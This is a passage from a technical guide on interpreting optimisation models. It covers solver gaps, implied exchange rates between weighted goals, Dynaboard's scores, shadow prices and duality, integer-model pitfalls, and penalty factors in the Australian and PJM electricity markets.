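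Solver tolerances complicate the picture. In models with whole-number decisions, such as who works which shift, a solver often stops once it has proved that its plan is close enough to the best possible one. Gurobi calls the permitted distance the gap, and carries it over when it moves to the next goal. When minimising, the later pass may accept any value of the earlier goal up to the largest of these three:

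- the best value found
- the proven lower bound plus the relative gap times the size of the best value
- the proven lower bound plus the absolute gap

Suppose the first pass finds a plan with 20 late orders and proves that no plan has fewer than 19, and the user has set a relative gap of 10%. The limit is then 19 + 2 = 21. The later passes may add a late order, and they will do so to save one dollar if nothing better is available, even though nobody chose that trade. The price of a late order is effectively zero up to 21 and infinite beyond that, so the accurate statement is "the plan may accept one extra late order for any saving, however small, but never a second".

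A tolerance that the user sets deliberately has the same effect, with a wider band. If several goals share a level, Gurobi applies the loosest of their tolerances to the whole level, so slack meant for one goal also loosens the others. In models without whole-number decisions, Gurobi protects the higher goals by another method and ignores the relative tolerance, so an analyst shouldn't report a 5% tolerance in such a model as a 5% band.

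### Errors that change a rate unnoticed

A correctly calculated exchange rate can still be applied to the wrong quantity, probably most often because a sum is confused with an average. At the workshop, one worker's point is worth $40 only if the code adds up the points of all 25 workers. If it averages them, one worker's lost point lowers the average by 1/25 of a point, which is worth $1.60, and $40 is the rate for taking a point from every worker at once. Averaging also makes each person count for less as the team grows, so with 40 staff, one worker's point would be worth $1.

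Double counting has the opposite effect. If each late order also leads to a $100 refund that is already part of the cost, one more late order adds $500 to the plan's total in dollar terms. If it also annoys the staff enough to lose two points, it adds $580. Counting the refund separately is a mistake if the $400 already includes it, but not if the $400 covers only lost goodwill, which is a separate harm. To find such overlaps, the analyst should follow one real event, such as a late order, through every term it changes.

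Timefold mentions an overtime rule that could count both the minutes of overtime and the number of employees who work any. With a weight of 1 on each count, an employee's first minute of overtime adds 2 to the score and every later minute adds 1. The solver therefore tends to give more overtime to employees who already have some. A team might want that, but a report that gave only the rate per minute would omit it.

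Terms can also cover different periods. Suppose the cost is for one week but the satisfaction score comes from a survey run every 13 weeks. A lost point may then reflect 13 weeks of discontent, so a rate of $40 a point works out to about $3 for each of those weeks. The statement should give the period for both sides, as in "$40 of this week's spending for one point on the quarterly survey".

A range's effect on the exchange rate is harder to notice when the code calculates the range from the data. A language model might write a program that divides each cost by the highest cost in that week's data. If the highest cost is $10,000 one week and $20,000 the next, the dollar value of a point doubles even though nobody has edited the program. The analyst should either report the rate for a particular run and say that it changes with the data, or replace the calculated range with a fixed one.

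Finally, the weights can imply a rate that the solver does not apply. Gurobi advises against weights below a millionth, because the solver may in effect ignore a goal whose contribution is smaller than its tolerances. But a goal measured in small units, such as dollars instead of thousands of dollars, can have a small weight and still matter, because the weight multiplies a large number. The analyst should therefore check how much the whole term can change the objective before deciding that the goal has no effect.

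### Dynaboard's estimated exchange rates

A designer can try to estimate exchange rates from data instead of choosing ranges by hand. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, did this for a website that ranked language models. The site tested each model on performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and combined the results into one number, the Dynascore. The researchers argued from economics that people who consult a ranking are like consumers, and that a ranking by accuracy alone suits only those who care about nothing else.

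To convert memory into performance, Dynaboard sorted the models by performance. For each adjacent pair, it divided the difference in memory by the difference in performance and ignored the sign, then averaged the results. Ma and colleagues called this the *average marginal rate of substitution* and divided memory by it. In their example, an average of 0.5 gigabytes per point of accuracy makes each gigabyte saved worth two points.

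Dynaboard set the weights separately, by default putting half on performance and dividing the other half equally among the remaining measures. Ma and colleagues reasoned that equal weights for everything would favour models that were small and fast but useless. With five measures, memory gets a weight of 0.125. For the numbers in their example, the conversion formula gives (0.125/0.5) ÷ (0.5/1) = 0.5, so a gigabyte is worth half a point in the final score, a quarter of the estimated rate. Users could change the weights, which changed the exchange rates as well as the ranking.

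The estimate rests on the strong assumption that all the models are equally desirable overall, so that any extra performance must come with a loss of equal value. Some models contradict this by beating others on both measures, and ignoring the sign was a way to keep them in the calculation. Even where the assumption holds, the differences between existing models reflect what their builders achieved. They are closer to the trade-off rate, which is what must be given up to move from one available option to another, than to a rate that any user would accept. Ma and colleagues recognised that users differ and offered the figures only as a starting point.

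The average can also depend heavily on one pair of models. For Ma and colleagues' published results on sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), the formula gives about 2.4 gigabytes per point. Most of that comes from RoBERTa and T5, which differ by 0.54 points in performance and 4.92 gigabytes in memory. Without T5, the average would be about 0.7, and a gigabyte would be worth more than three times as many points. Ma and colleagues note that scores change as models join the ranking and that scores from different tasks are not comparable.

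The usual alternative, measuring each result in standard deviations from the mean, also has problems. It often ranked T5 below a baseline that gives every text the same answer, because T5's memory use was unusually high. The Dynascore avoided this, but on sentiment analysis it gave the same baseline 57.94 and a simple model called FastText 57.39, although FastText's performance was 53.32 and the baseline's was 35.93. The baseline gets full marks for fairness and robustness because the tests for both check whether the answer changes when the wording does, and its answer never changes.

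Dynabench, the platform that hosted Dynaboard, later moved from Facebook to MLCommons, an engineering consortium that formed a working group to develop it. The consortium's announcement covers collecting data and hosting competitions but doesn't mention the Dynascore. In *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking*, Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2022) applied the Dynascore to search systems that find passages of text in answer to a query, scoring them on accuracy, cost and delay.

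When Santhanam and colleagues put half the weight on accuracy and a quarter each on cost and delay, a medium setting of a system called ColBERTv2 came first on one of their two datasets, scoring 19.127 against 19.118 for the small setting. With weights of 0.4 on accuracy, 0.4 on cost and 0.2 on delay, the small setting came first. A rival system, BT-SPLADE-L, generally won when cost and delay counted for much more than accuracy. They therefore also plotted the winner for a grid of weights, so readers can see how far their own priorities would have to move before a different system won.

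## Putting a price on hard limits

A hard constraint has no weight, so the conversion formula doesn't apply to it. It still trades one goal against another, because meeting it means giving up some of another goal. The analyst can measure this trade-off for the current plan with the shadow price, which is the change in the best attainable objective value when the limit moves by one unit.

A fictional call centre must cover 100 hours each weekend. Regular staff cost $20 an hour and agency staff cost $30. An agreement limits the regular staff to a combined 60 of those hours. The cheapest plan uses all 60 regular hours and 40 agency hours, and costs $2,400. If the limit were 61, a regular hour would replace an agency hour and the cost would fall to $2,390. The shadow price of the limit is therefore $10 an hour.

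The price stays at $10 for any limit between 0 and 100 hours. In that range the lowest possible cost is 3,000 − 10L dollars, where L is the limit. Above 100 there are no agency hours left to replace, so the cost stays at $2,000.

| Limit on regular hours | Regular and agency hours | Lowest cost | Saved by one more hour | Added by one hour less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 and 60 | $2,600 | $10 | $10 |
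| 60 | 60 and 40 | $2,400 | $10 | $10 |
| 100 | 100 and 0 | $2,000 | $0 | $10 |
| 120 | 100 and 0 | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |

The lowest cost, as a function of the limit, is a *value function*. *A Unified Framework for Multistage and Multilevel Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (2021) describes the slope of such a function as a price on additional resources, and notes that building the whole function is hard even for linear models. Analysts therefore usually use only its slope near the current limit.

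The shadow price of $10 is a premium on top of the normal wage of $20, which the objective already includes. The most a manager should pay for an extra weekend hour is therefore $20 + $10 = $30. If she compares a regular employee's offer of $28 with the $10 alone, she will refuse it and then pay an agency $30 for the same hour. If the staff were on fixed salaries and the objective left out their wages, the shadow price itself would be $30. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* warns about the manager's mistake and defines the shadow price as the most one should pay in costs that the objective does not already include.

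A solver reports a limit's shadow price in the units of the objective, which may not be dollars. If the workshop's model had a limit on machine hours with a shadow price of 0.002 per hour, the analyst would divide by the slope for cost, 0.00005 per dollar, to get $40 an hour. Some of that $40 may reflect fewer late orders or happier staff rather than cash, since the workshop's objective also counts those as gains.

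### Where the price comes from

The shadow price comes out of a proof that no cheaper plan exists. Let r be the regular hours and a the agency hours. The model is a *linear programme*, meaning that the objective and the constraints are all linear and the variables can take fractional values:

minimise 20r + 30a, subject to r + a ≥ 100, r ≤ 60, r ≥ 0, a ≥ 0

Multiplying the first constraint by 30 gives 30r + 30a ≥ 3,000. Multiplying the second by 10 gives 10r ≤ 600. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 20r + 30a ≥ 2,400. The left side is the cost, so every plan that satisfies both constraints costs at least $2,400, and the plan with 60 regular hours costs exactly that much.

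The multipliers in this proof, 30 and 10, are the shadow prices. With y and z in their place, the same steps show that the cost is at least 100y − 60z. The proof works if neither multiplier is negative and if the combined constraints never charge more for an hour than it really costs, which requires y − z ≤ 20 for regular hours and y ≤ 30 for agency hours. Finding the strongest proof of this kind is an optimisation problem in its own right, called the *dual*:

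maximise 100y − 60z, subject to y − z ≤ 20, y ≤ 30, y ≥ 0, z ≥ 0

If a linear programme has a best plan, the highest bound from the dual equals the lowest cost. Changing the limit from 60 to L changes the bound to 100y − Lz. As long as y = 30 and z = 10 remain the best multipliers, raising the limit by one hour lowers the cost by z, or $10. The multiplier y is also a price. Covering one more hour would add $30 to the cost, because only the agency could supply it.

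Under *complementary slackness*, a limit has a price of zero if the plan leaves part of it unused. When its limit is 120 hours, the call centre uses only 100, so raising the limit to 121 is worth nothing. *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2024), from ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas power grid, applies the same rule. A transmission line with spare capacity has a price of zero, while a full line has a positive price in dollars per megawatt, equal to the rise in the system's running costs if the line's limit fell by one megawatt. ERCOT also caps these prices, and lets the solver exceed a limit once the limit's price reaches the cap.

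An analyst can't judge the price of a limit by how busy the resource looks. *Unified Concept of Bottleneck* (Mukherjee and Chatterjee, 2006) gives an example in which 12 customers arrive an hour and must be served by two servers in turn. The first can handle six an hour and the second four. Both are always busy and the longer queue forms in front of the first, but speeding up the first server would not get any more customers through.

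### A limit with two prices

With the limit at exactly 100 hours, regular staff cover the whole weekend for $2,000. Raising the limit to 101 saves nothing, because there is no agency hour to replace. Lowering it to 99 replaces one regular hour with an agency hour, which adds $10. The limit's price is therefore $0 for loosening and $10 for tightening.

Such a solution is *degenerate*, meaning that more constraints hold exactly than are needed to determine the plan. Here the coverage rule, the limit on regular hours and the rule that agency hours can't be negative all hold exactly, though two would be enough to determine the two unknowns. In the dual, the bound becomes 100y − 100z, and every pair with y between 20 and 30 and z = y − 20 gives the same $2,000, so the multiplier on the limit, z, can be anything from 0 to 10.

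Ho (2000), in *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming*, calls the two ends of such a range the buying price and the selling price. For a limit like the call centre's, the smallest multiplier is the value of one more unit and the largest is the loss from one unit less. Solvers typically print only one multiplier. If it is $10, the manager may bargain for a looser limit that would save her nothing, and if it is $0, the staff may ask for a tighter limit, believing it is free.

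Ho's example has three minimum requirements and a lowest cost of 254. Two sets of multipliers, (0, 10, 13.5) and (18, 10, 0), each prove that 254 is the minimum. Ho raised each requirement by 0.1 and solved the model again. The cost rose by 1.8 for the first requirement and 1.35 for the third, although lowering either one saved nothing. A reader who saw only one of the sets could wrongly conclude from its zero that the corresponding requirement was free to raise.

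An analyst can look for this problem in the sensitivity report, which usually lists next to each price how far the limit can rise or fall before the price stops being valid. Ho shows that the printed price is right for an increase if the allowable increase is above zero, and right for a decrease if the allowable decrease is above zero. At the call centre's limit of 100, a printed price of $10 would come with an allowable increase of zero, so the analyst would have to find the price for an increase by raising the limit slightly and solving again.

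Researchers have published warnings about these reports for decades. Jansen, de Jong and colleagues (1997) reviewed the subject in *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming: just be careful!* and described the problems that standard software can cause. They also tested more complete methods on a large oil refinery model and found them practical. Koltai and Terlaky (2000) warned in *The difference between the managerial and mathematical interpretation of sensitivity analysis results* that misreading a price or range could lead to wrong decisions with considerable financial losses. Their production-planning example shows how the mistake can happen but not how often companies make it.

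The manager needs the range over which the cost changes at a constant rate, and that range depends only on the data. Most software packages instead report the range over which a *basis*, the set of variables the algorithm uses to calculate the solution, stays optimal. Several bases can describe the same degenerate plan, so the printed range, though mathematically correct, can depend on which basis the algorithm stopped at.

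Dimény and Koltai (2020), in *Supporting Operations Management Decisions with LP Parametric Analyses Using AIMMS*, found the problem in a six-month production plan with hiring, firing and stock. They changed one month's demand to make the solution degenerate. CPLEX, a widely used commercial solver, then gave the first month's demand a price of −24.18, which was valid only if that demand fell.

A manager may most need to know what happens beyond the range where a price holds, which even a correct price and range don't show. Dimény and Koltai compare three small models in which a limit stands at 14.5. In all three, the price is 1.04 and holds up to 15. Past 15, it drops to 1.00 in the first model and 0.43 in the third, while the second has no feasible plan. Dimény and Koltai therefore recommend calculating the best objective value over the limit's whole feasible range. That seems well worth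 the extra computing time for a single limit that people are arguing about.

### When staff come in blocks

Suppose the agency supplies staff only in eight-hour blocks, at $240 each. The call centre still covers 100 hours and pays regular staff only for the hours they work.

| Limit on regular hours | Agency blocks | Regular hours worked | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 6 | 52 | $2,480 |
| 60 | 5 | 60 | $2,400 |
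| 61 to 67 | 5 | 60 | $2,400 |
| 68 | 4 | 68 | $2,320 |
| 76 | 3 | 76 | $2,240 |

Raising the limit by one to seven hours saves nothing, because the centre still needs five blocks. Raising it by eight hours removes one block and saves $80. Lowering the limit by just one hour costs $80, because the centre has to buy a sixth block. The limit therefore costs $10 an hour only as an average over eight-hour steps.

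Models with whole-number decisions are called *integer* models, or *mixed-integer* if some variables can be fractional. Gurobi's *Why can't I get the Pi values for a MIP problem* explains that shadow prices are not well defined for these models and that the solver does not provide them. An analyst can still get a number in two ways, but both can mislead.

One way to price a limit in a model with whole-number decisions is to solve the model, fix those decisions at their chosen values, and compute the prices in the remaining problem. At the call centre, this would fix the agency staff at five blocks. No increase in the limit could then save anything, so the price of one more hour would be zero, even though raising the limit by eight hours would save $80. Gurobi advises against relying on these prices because they give little or no information about what happens when the whole-number decisions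 change.

The other way is to *relax* the model, which means letting the whole-number variables take fractional values. *CvxCluster* (2026) describes a system for assigning tasks to servers that gets its shadow prices this way. The same approach gives $10 an hour for the call centre, which would be the price if the agency sold fractions of a block. Such a price is probably a fair guide when each task is tiny compared with the whole system, but a poor one when a single block makes up a fifth of the agency's hours.

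A language model can make either figure sound authoritative. *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (Venkatachalam, 2025) lists dual variables among the results that language models can explain to managers, although its case study uses a mixed-integer supply-chain model.

The safer method is to change the limit and solve again. The analyst picks a change that could really happen, such as one more employee's shift, and changes nothing else in the model. The difference between the two lowest costs is the price of that change. She should repeat this in both directions and for several step sizes, and Gurobi's scenario feature can help. She also has to check the solver's permitted optimality gap. With a 5% gap, the solver could stop at a $2,400 plan that costs up to $120 more than the best one, and that error is larger than the $80 she is trying to measure.

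If the report needs a single number, the *average shadow price* is a possible choice. Kim and Cho (1988), in *A shadow price in integer programming for management decision*, proposed it after earlier definitions had run into trouble, some of them by putting a positive price on goods that were free. If C(w) is the lowest cost after the limit rises by w, the average shadow price is

the largest value of (C(0) − C(w)) ÷ w over all w > 0

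For the call centre, the ratio is zero for one to seven hours, $10 for eight, and never higher than $10 after that, so the average shadow price is $10. Mukherjee and Chatterjee adapt the definition to limits that can change only in whole units. They call the saving from the first unit the marginal unit shadow price, which here is $0. Chatterjee and Mukherjee (2006) show that the two prices are equal if each extra unit saves no more than the one before. Blocks break that condition because the first seven hours save nothing and the eighth saves money.

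The average shadow price depends heavily on the starting limit, which is easy to miss from its name. With a limit of 64 hours, the centre still buys five blocks and uses only 60 regular hours. Raising the limit by four hours would let it buy one block fewer and save $80, so the average shadow price is $20 an hour, even though four hours of the existing limit are unused. In a linear programme, those unused hours would make the shadow price zero. A report on an integer model should therefore state the size of the increase as well as the saving, as in "raising the limit from 64 to 68 hours would save $80, and a smaller increase would save nothing".

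Changing one limit at a time can also miss savings that need two changes together. Mukherjee and Chatterjee describe a project in which a two-day task runs in parallel with two one-day tasks done one after the other. Shortening any single task leaves the project at two days, because the other path still takes that long. Shortening both the long task and one of the short ones finishes the project sooner. Crema (1995), in *Average shadow price in a Mixed Integer Linear Programming problem*, extended the average shadow price to mixed-integer models, and Mukherjee and Chatterjee credit the same work with pricing packages of several limits.

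### A cap that acts as a weight

Some models cap a goal instead of including it in the objective. At the clinic in the opening example, buying out h of the 24 unwanted night hours adds 2h² dollars to the wage bill. If the model caps unwanted hours at 14, the clinic buys out ten hours for $200, and the shadow price of the cap is the slope 4h at that point, or $40 an hour. A weight of 40 gave the same roster.

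The match follows from the standard method for handling constraints. To minimise a cost f₀ while keeping v at or below a cap of ε, one can minimise

f₀ + λ(v − ε)

with a suitable multiplier λ. Because λε is a constant, it has no effect on which plan is best, and what remains is f₀ + λv, a weighted sum with λ as the weight. *Duality in Optimization* (2026), a visual tutorial, describes this multiplier as the local slope of the objective at the boundary where the constraint binds. A manager who types "no more than 14 unwanted hours" has therefore accepted a price of $40 an hour for this week, perhaps without knowing it.

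The cap and the weight give different results when conditions change. If the agency premium doubles to 4h², the cap still leaves 14 unwanted hours, and its implied price rises to $80 an hour. A weight of 40 would keep the price at $40 and let the unwanted hours rise to 19. The choice determines whether a higher premium leads to more agency spending or more unwanted hours for nurses, so the report should state which one the model uses.

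In a linear model, replacing a hard limit with a charge equal to its multiplier may not reproduce the plan. At the call centre, removing the 60-hour limit and adding a charge of $10 for each regular hour makes both kinds of staff cost $30 an hour. Every mix then has the same total cost, so the solver might return anything from 0 to 100 regular hours. At $9 it would use only regular staff and at $11 only agency staff, so no charge reliably produces the 60 regular hours that the limit did.

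In other models, no weight can produce the capped plan, even as a tie. Suppose the clinic's agency offers only two contracts, one that covers 12 unwanted hours for $700 and one that covers all 24 for $1,000. A cap of 12 unwanted hours selects the smaller contract. In a weighted sum, that contract scores better than no contract only if the weight is above $58 an hour, and better than the larger contract only if the weight is below $25. The report should then state that removing the last 12 unwanted hours would cost another $300 and that accepting 12 more would save $700.

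Kinks in the objective are another source of doubt. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) credits the economist Leonid Kantorovich with showing that the multiplier equals the shadow price, but cautions that this may not hold for problems with piecewise linear functions. The call centre's limit of 100 hours is at such a kink, so a range of multipliers fits it.

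### The cost of a rule and its worth

The call centre's $10 shadow price is the difference between two wage rates. It does not include what a free weekend is worth to the staff, which was presumably the reason for the agreement, so it stays at $10 whatever premium they would want for each extra weekend hour. If they would want $15, the limit is worth more to them than it costs the employer. If they would accept $5, both sides could gain from a higher limit.

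A rule with a price of zero can still be useful. A limit of 120 hours has a price of zero on a weekend with 100 hours to cover, but on a weekend with 150 it would spare the regular staff 30 hours of work, and its price would be $10.

The shadow price also covers only the last unit of the rule. To find the cost of the whole rule, the analyst removes it and solves again. Without any limit, the call centre would spend $2,000, so the agreement costs $400 a weekend. That equals $10 for each of the 40 agency hours because the shadow price is constant over that range. At the clinic, the last of the ten hours bought out costs $40, but the whole cap costs $200, which is half of ten times $40.

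A manager who has seen the $10 and the $400 and keeps the agreement has at least accepted those costs. She hasn't accepted the cost of a limit that a language model added unprompted, such as the maximum of five shifts per nurse in the clinic's inventory. Before she can decide whether to keep it, she needs to know that she never asked for it and what it costs her.

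## Reading penalty terms

The call centre's manager may be willing to let regular staff work past the 60-hour limit if the model charges for it. With v for the hours over the limit and p for the charge per hour, the model becomes

minimise 20r + 30a + pv, subject to r + a ≥ 100, r ≤ 60 + v, and r, a, v ≥ 0

In the objective, a regular hour past the limit now costs 20 + p dollars, while an agency hour still costs $30. With a penalty of $9, the regular hour is cheaper, so the solver gives all 100 hours to regular staff and the plan runs 40 hours over the limit. With a penalty of $11, the agency hour is cheaper, so the plan stays within the limit. A penalty of $11,000 gives the same plan.

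| Penalty | Hours over the limit | Wage bill | Penalty in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 an hour | 40 | $2,000 | $360 |
| $11 an hour | 0 | $2,400 | $0 |
| $11,000 an hour | 0 | $2,400 | $0 |
| $1 × v² | 5 | $2,350 | $25 |
| $100 × v² | 0.05 | $2,399.50 | $0.25 |

A linear penalty caps how much the solver will spend per unit to respect a limit. Keeping this limit costs $10 for each hour that goes to the agency, so a solver with an $11 penalty keeps it. If the agency raised its rate to $32, keeping the limit would cost $12 an hour, and the same solver would exceed it by 40 hours. In the dual problem that produces shadow prices, the penalty p adds the constraint z ≤ p, so the limit's shadow price z can never exceed the penalty. With p = 9, the best multipliers are z = 9 and y = 29, and 100 × 29 − 60 × 9 gives $2,360, which is the wage bill plus the penalty in the table's first row.

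### When a penalty works like a hard limit

Let C(v) be the lowest wage bill when staff may exceed the limit by v hours. The solver then minimises C(v) + pv. Keeping the limit is the best choice if no overrun lowers that total, which means that p must be at least

the largest value of (C(0) − C(v)) ÷ v over all v > 0

If p is above this threshold, every best plan keeps the limit, and mathematicians call the penalty *exact*. Raising an exact penalty doesn't change which plans are best. If p equals the threshold, some plan that breaks the limit ties with the best plan that keeps it. If p is lower, some plan that breaks the limit beats every plan that keeps it. This assumes that at least one plan keeps the limit.

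For the call centre, each of the first 40 hours over the limit saves $10, so the threshold is $10. In any linear programme, the threshold equals the shadow price for loosening the limit, because the first unit saves at least as much as any later one. In a model with whole-number decisions, the threshold equals the average shadow price, because both have the same formula. When the agency sold eight-hour blocks and the limit was 64 hours, the average shadow price was $20. A penalty of $11 would therefore let the plan run four hours over, although the same penalty is enough to enforce the limit when the agency sells single hours.

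A squared penalty, by contrast, adds almost nothing for the first minutes of overrun, because its slope is zero at the limit. With a penalty of $1 × v², the fifth hour over the limit saves $10 and adds $9 to the penalty, while the sixth saves $10 and adds $11, so the plan runs five hours over. If the coefficient is k instead of 1, the overrun is 5/k hours. A coefficient of 100 still leaves three minutes, and no coefficient removes the overrun completely. If staff could work only whole hours, any coefficient above 10 would keep the plan within the limit, because the first hour over would add more to the penalty than it saved.

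### Penalties that value something and penalties that enforce something

Suppose the staff agreement sets a bonus of $11 for each weekend hour past 60. A penalty of $11 then measures a real cost, and the report can state it as a valuation. But a developer who only wanted the solver to keep to the limit could have picked $11, $500 or $11,000, because any penalty above $10 would work. A penalty chosen only to put the limit ahead of the wage bill is a *priority penalty*.

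Developers also use large penalties to keep a model solvable. If the agency has only 30 hours to sell, no plan can cover 100 hours within the limit. With a hard limit, the solver would find no solution and the manager would have no roster. With a penalty of $11,000 an hour, it returns a plan with 70 regular hours, ten over the limit. The penalty adds $110,000 to the objective, but nobody pays that amount, and the wage bill is $2,300.

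An accurate description of this kind of penalty is "the plan keeps to 60 hours if it can, and the $11,000 is there only to enforce that". Reporting it as "an hour over the limit is worth $11,000" is an error, because the developer never judged an hour to be worth that much, and a member of staff who read the sentence could fairly ask why her employer pays her so little for working one. The objective does contain that exchange rate, though, and the solver would exceed the limit if keeping to it ever cost more than $11,000 an hour.

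The analyst can't tell a valuation from a priority penalty by looking at the plan, since penalties of $11 and $11,000 lead to the same one. Size is also weak evidence, because a large penalty can be a real cost, such as a fine of $11,000 for each breach. The best evidence is the reason somebody gave for the number. The penalty is a valuation if new evidence about the harm would change the number, and a priority penalty if only a change in another penalty or the agency's top rate would. When a language model wrote the code, a comment beside the penalty may give a reason that the model invented along with the number, so the report should list the purpose as unknown until a person confirms it.

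### The Australian schedule

Electricity markets have used such penalties for years, and some operators publish them. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) uses a linear programme to decide every five minutes how much power each generator in the eastern and southern states should produce. Sometimes no plan can satisfy every limit at once, and the solver needs to know which limit to break. AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) has 50 entries, most with a factor that sets the cost of breaking one type of limit:

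cost of a violation = factor × market price cap × megawatts of violation

The market price cap is the highest price the spot market can reach. The result is in dollars per hour, so a violation lasting one five-minute interval costs a twelfth of it. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) gives a cap of $23,200 per megawatt-hour (MWh) from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027. The dollar figures below combine that cap with factors from version 6.0 of the schedule, dated June 2024.

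| What the limit protects | Factor | Penalty per MWh | AEMO's written reason for the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero output from a unit that is out of service | 1,160 | $26.9 million | Must exceed the factor for ramp rates (how fast a unit can change its output), which is 1,155 |
| Equipment, after a failure elsewhere on the grid | 360 | $8.35 million | Must exceed the factor for customers' supply, because AEMO would cut supply to stay within these limits |
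| Customers' supply | 150 | $3.48 million | Must exceed the combined factors for standby services at four units |
| Lines, against overheating | 30 | $696,000 | Must exceed 1, so that the solver uses expensive generators first |
| The market, against payment shortfalls between regions | 2 by default | $46,400 | Must be below the factors for system security |

The reasons in the table explain why one limit ranks above another, but none of them derives a figure from the cost of a blackout or a damaged line. If the factors were valuations, a megawatt scheduled on a switched-off generator would be nearly eight times as bad as a megawatt cut from customers. The factors make sense as an order of priority, because a plan that relies on a switched-off generator won't work. The factor for the limit on scheduling a switched-off generator was once 360. The factor for the limit on how much power a generator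 has offered rose from 80 to 1,135, and AEMO's comment on it concerns only its rank.

AEMO sets nearly all the penalties above the price cap, for the same reason that underlies the exact-penalty result. Generators may offer power at any price up to the cap. If the penalty for breaking a limit were lower than the cap, the solver would break the limit rather than use a generator whose offer exceeded the penalty.

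AEMO's *Constraint Relaxation Procedure* (2017) includes a worked example that uses the cap at the time, $14,200. Two regions each need 300 megawatts. The first has a 600-megawatt generator priced at $50 per MWh, the second has a 100-megawatt generator priced at $60, and the line between them can carry 150 megawatts, so the second region is 50 megawatts short. The solver overloads the line because the penalty for doing so is $21.3 million an hour, compared with $106.5 million for cutting customers' supply and $262.7 million for running the second generator beyond its maximum.

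The penalty then enters the price of electricity. One more megawatt in the second region would have to come over the overloaded line, so the solver sets the region's price at $426,050 per MWh. AEMO calls this added cost "artificial" and removes it by raising the line's limit to just above the actual flow and solving again. The price falls to $60, and the generators keep their instructions from the first run. An operator that thought respecting the line's limit was really worth $426,000 would have had no reason to remove the added cost.

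Changes in the cap show the same thing. When the cap rose from $20,300 after 30 June 2026, every penalty that is a fixed multiple of it rose by about 14%, and the order stayed the same. Australia estimates the value of a reliable supply separately. AEMC (2025) describes its reliability standard as a trade-off between the cost of reliability and what customers are willing to pay for it. The Australian Energy Regulator publishes Values of Customer Reliability for this purpose and raised them by 3.81% for inflation (AER, 2025). An analyst who needs a price for lost supply should start from those values and ignore the factor of 150.

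A few entries in the schedule work differently, so a single label for the whole schedule would be wrong. For a planned network outage, AEMO uses two penalties to reduce the flow on a line in steps. The softer penalty is never higher than the price cap, and its formula uses a recent estimate of what the limit costs the market. Its dollar amount matters because AEMO wants the solver to break the limit when keeping it would make prices jump. Another entry, a factor of one millionth, only splits output among generators with equal offers.

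Factors also change between editions. AEMO's *Policy and process documentation* web page dates the current schedule 2 December 2025. McArdle's *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (2025) reproduced an AEMO notice of two changes from 19 September 2025: a new limit for periods of very low demand, with a factor of 3, and revised factors for some limits on a generator's energy output. A report that quotes a factor should give the edition it came from and the price cap on the day.

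### PJM's penalty factors and the price of electricity

PJM manages a grid that covers several states in the eastern United States. The October 2025 edition of its market manual defines the penalty factor as the most PJM will pay to keep the flow on a line within its limit (PJM, 2025). The default in the real-time market is $2,000 per MWh.

The cost of relieving a line depends on where the generator is. Suppose a generator offers power for $100 more than the general price, and each megawatt it adds takes 0.1 megawatts off the line. Relief then costs $1,000 per megawatt. If each added megawatt took only 0.04 megawatts off the line, relief would cost $2,500 per megawatt, and PJM's solver would not use the generator to relieve the line at the default factor.

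As long as generators that cost less than the penalty factor can keep the flow within the limit, the factor has no direct effect on prices. In the first case, the limit's shadow price is $1,000, and it would still be $1,000 if PJM raised the factor to $3,000. If those generators run out and the flow exceeds the limit, the factor sets the shadow price, which affects what buyers pay. A report on a penalty like this should therefore include whether the current plan breaks the limit.

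PJM's *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors* (2022) explains that PJM chose $2,000 because most limits had historically cost less than that to respect. Someone setting a priority penalty would reason the same way, but PJM, unlike AEMO, deliberately lets the penalty affect the price. Justia's summary of *Citadel FNGE Ltd. v. FERC* (2023) describes the factor as both an upper bound on PJM's costs and a signal to encourage investment that would relieve congestion.

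That signal can be hard to justify when the repair is already under way. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Approves Pause of PJM Transmission Constraint Penalty Factor in Virginia*, the federal energy regulator approved a temporary halt to the penalty factor on one Virginia peninsula, where work on the lines was causing "unjust" rates. PJM's manual now allows it to adjust the factor when an outage for a planned upgrade causes the congestion. A penalty introduced to enforce a constraint can also affect people's bills, and the report then has to cover that effect.

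For the day-ahead market, PJM gives the same limit two penalties. The solver run that decides which generators will operate uses a default of $30,000 per MWh, and a second run that calculates prices uses a default of $2,000. These penalties imply values for a megawatt over the limit that differ by a factor of 15. The first is meant to make the solver keep the limit, and the second determines how much a broken limit can add to prices.

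### Penalties that stack

An hour over the limit can add to several penalty terms at once, as the workshop's late orders can. Suppose the call centre's model charges $6 for each hour over the 60-hour limit and another $5 for each weekend hour beyond an employee's contract, and every hour past 60 incurs both penalties. Neither penalty alone would outweigh the $10 saving per hour, but together they come to $11, so the plan stays within the limit. A report that listed only the $6 penalty would lead readers to expect an overrun of 40 hours.

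Stacking can also upset an order of priority, because several small penalties can outweigh a large one. AEMO therefore requires some factors to exceed the sum of several others. The five standby services that raise the grid's frequency have factors of 10, 9, 8, 6 and 4, totalling 37. If four units fell short on all five at once, the total would be 148. AEMO set the factor for customers' supply at 150 so that the solver gives up those services before it cuts off any customers. Likewise, a direction to a generator on security grounds has a factor of 755, just above the combined 750 of two limits it may have to override (380 and 370). The limits on how a fast-starting generator starts up and shuts down have a factor of 1,130, just above the 1,125 that 755 and 370 add up to.

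These rules cover only the conflicts that AEMO counted. A limit on the output range within which a generator can provide a standby service has a factor of 70. AEMO notes that the solver will break two of these limits before it reports a supply shortfall. Three of them add up to 210, which is more than the shortfall's factor of 150, so for equal violations in megawatts the solver would cut supply instead. A lexicographic objective would keep the order of priority however many limits were in conflict.

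The stated reasons for penalty factors also need checking against the numbers. The factor of 1,160 also applies to a limit that holds a generator at its current output when it hasn't followed instructions. AEMO says the solver used to break this limit because the limit's factor was lower than the ramp-rate and availability factors combined, and that the new value prevents this. But those two factors are now 1,155 and 370, and their sum of 1,525 is still higher than 1,160. There may be another reason the conflict no longer occurs, but the factors don't show one.

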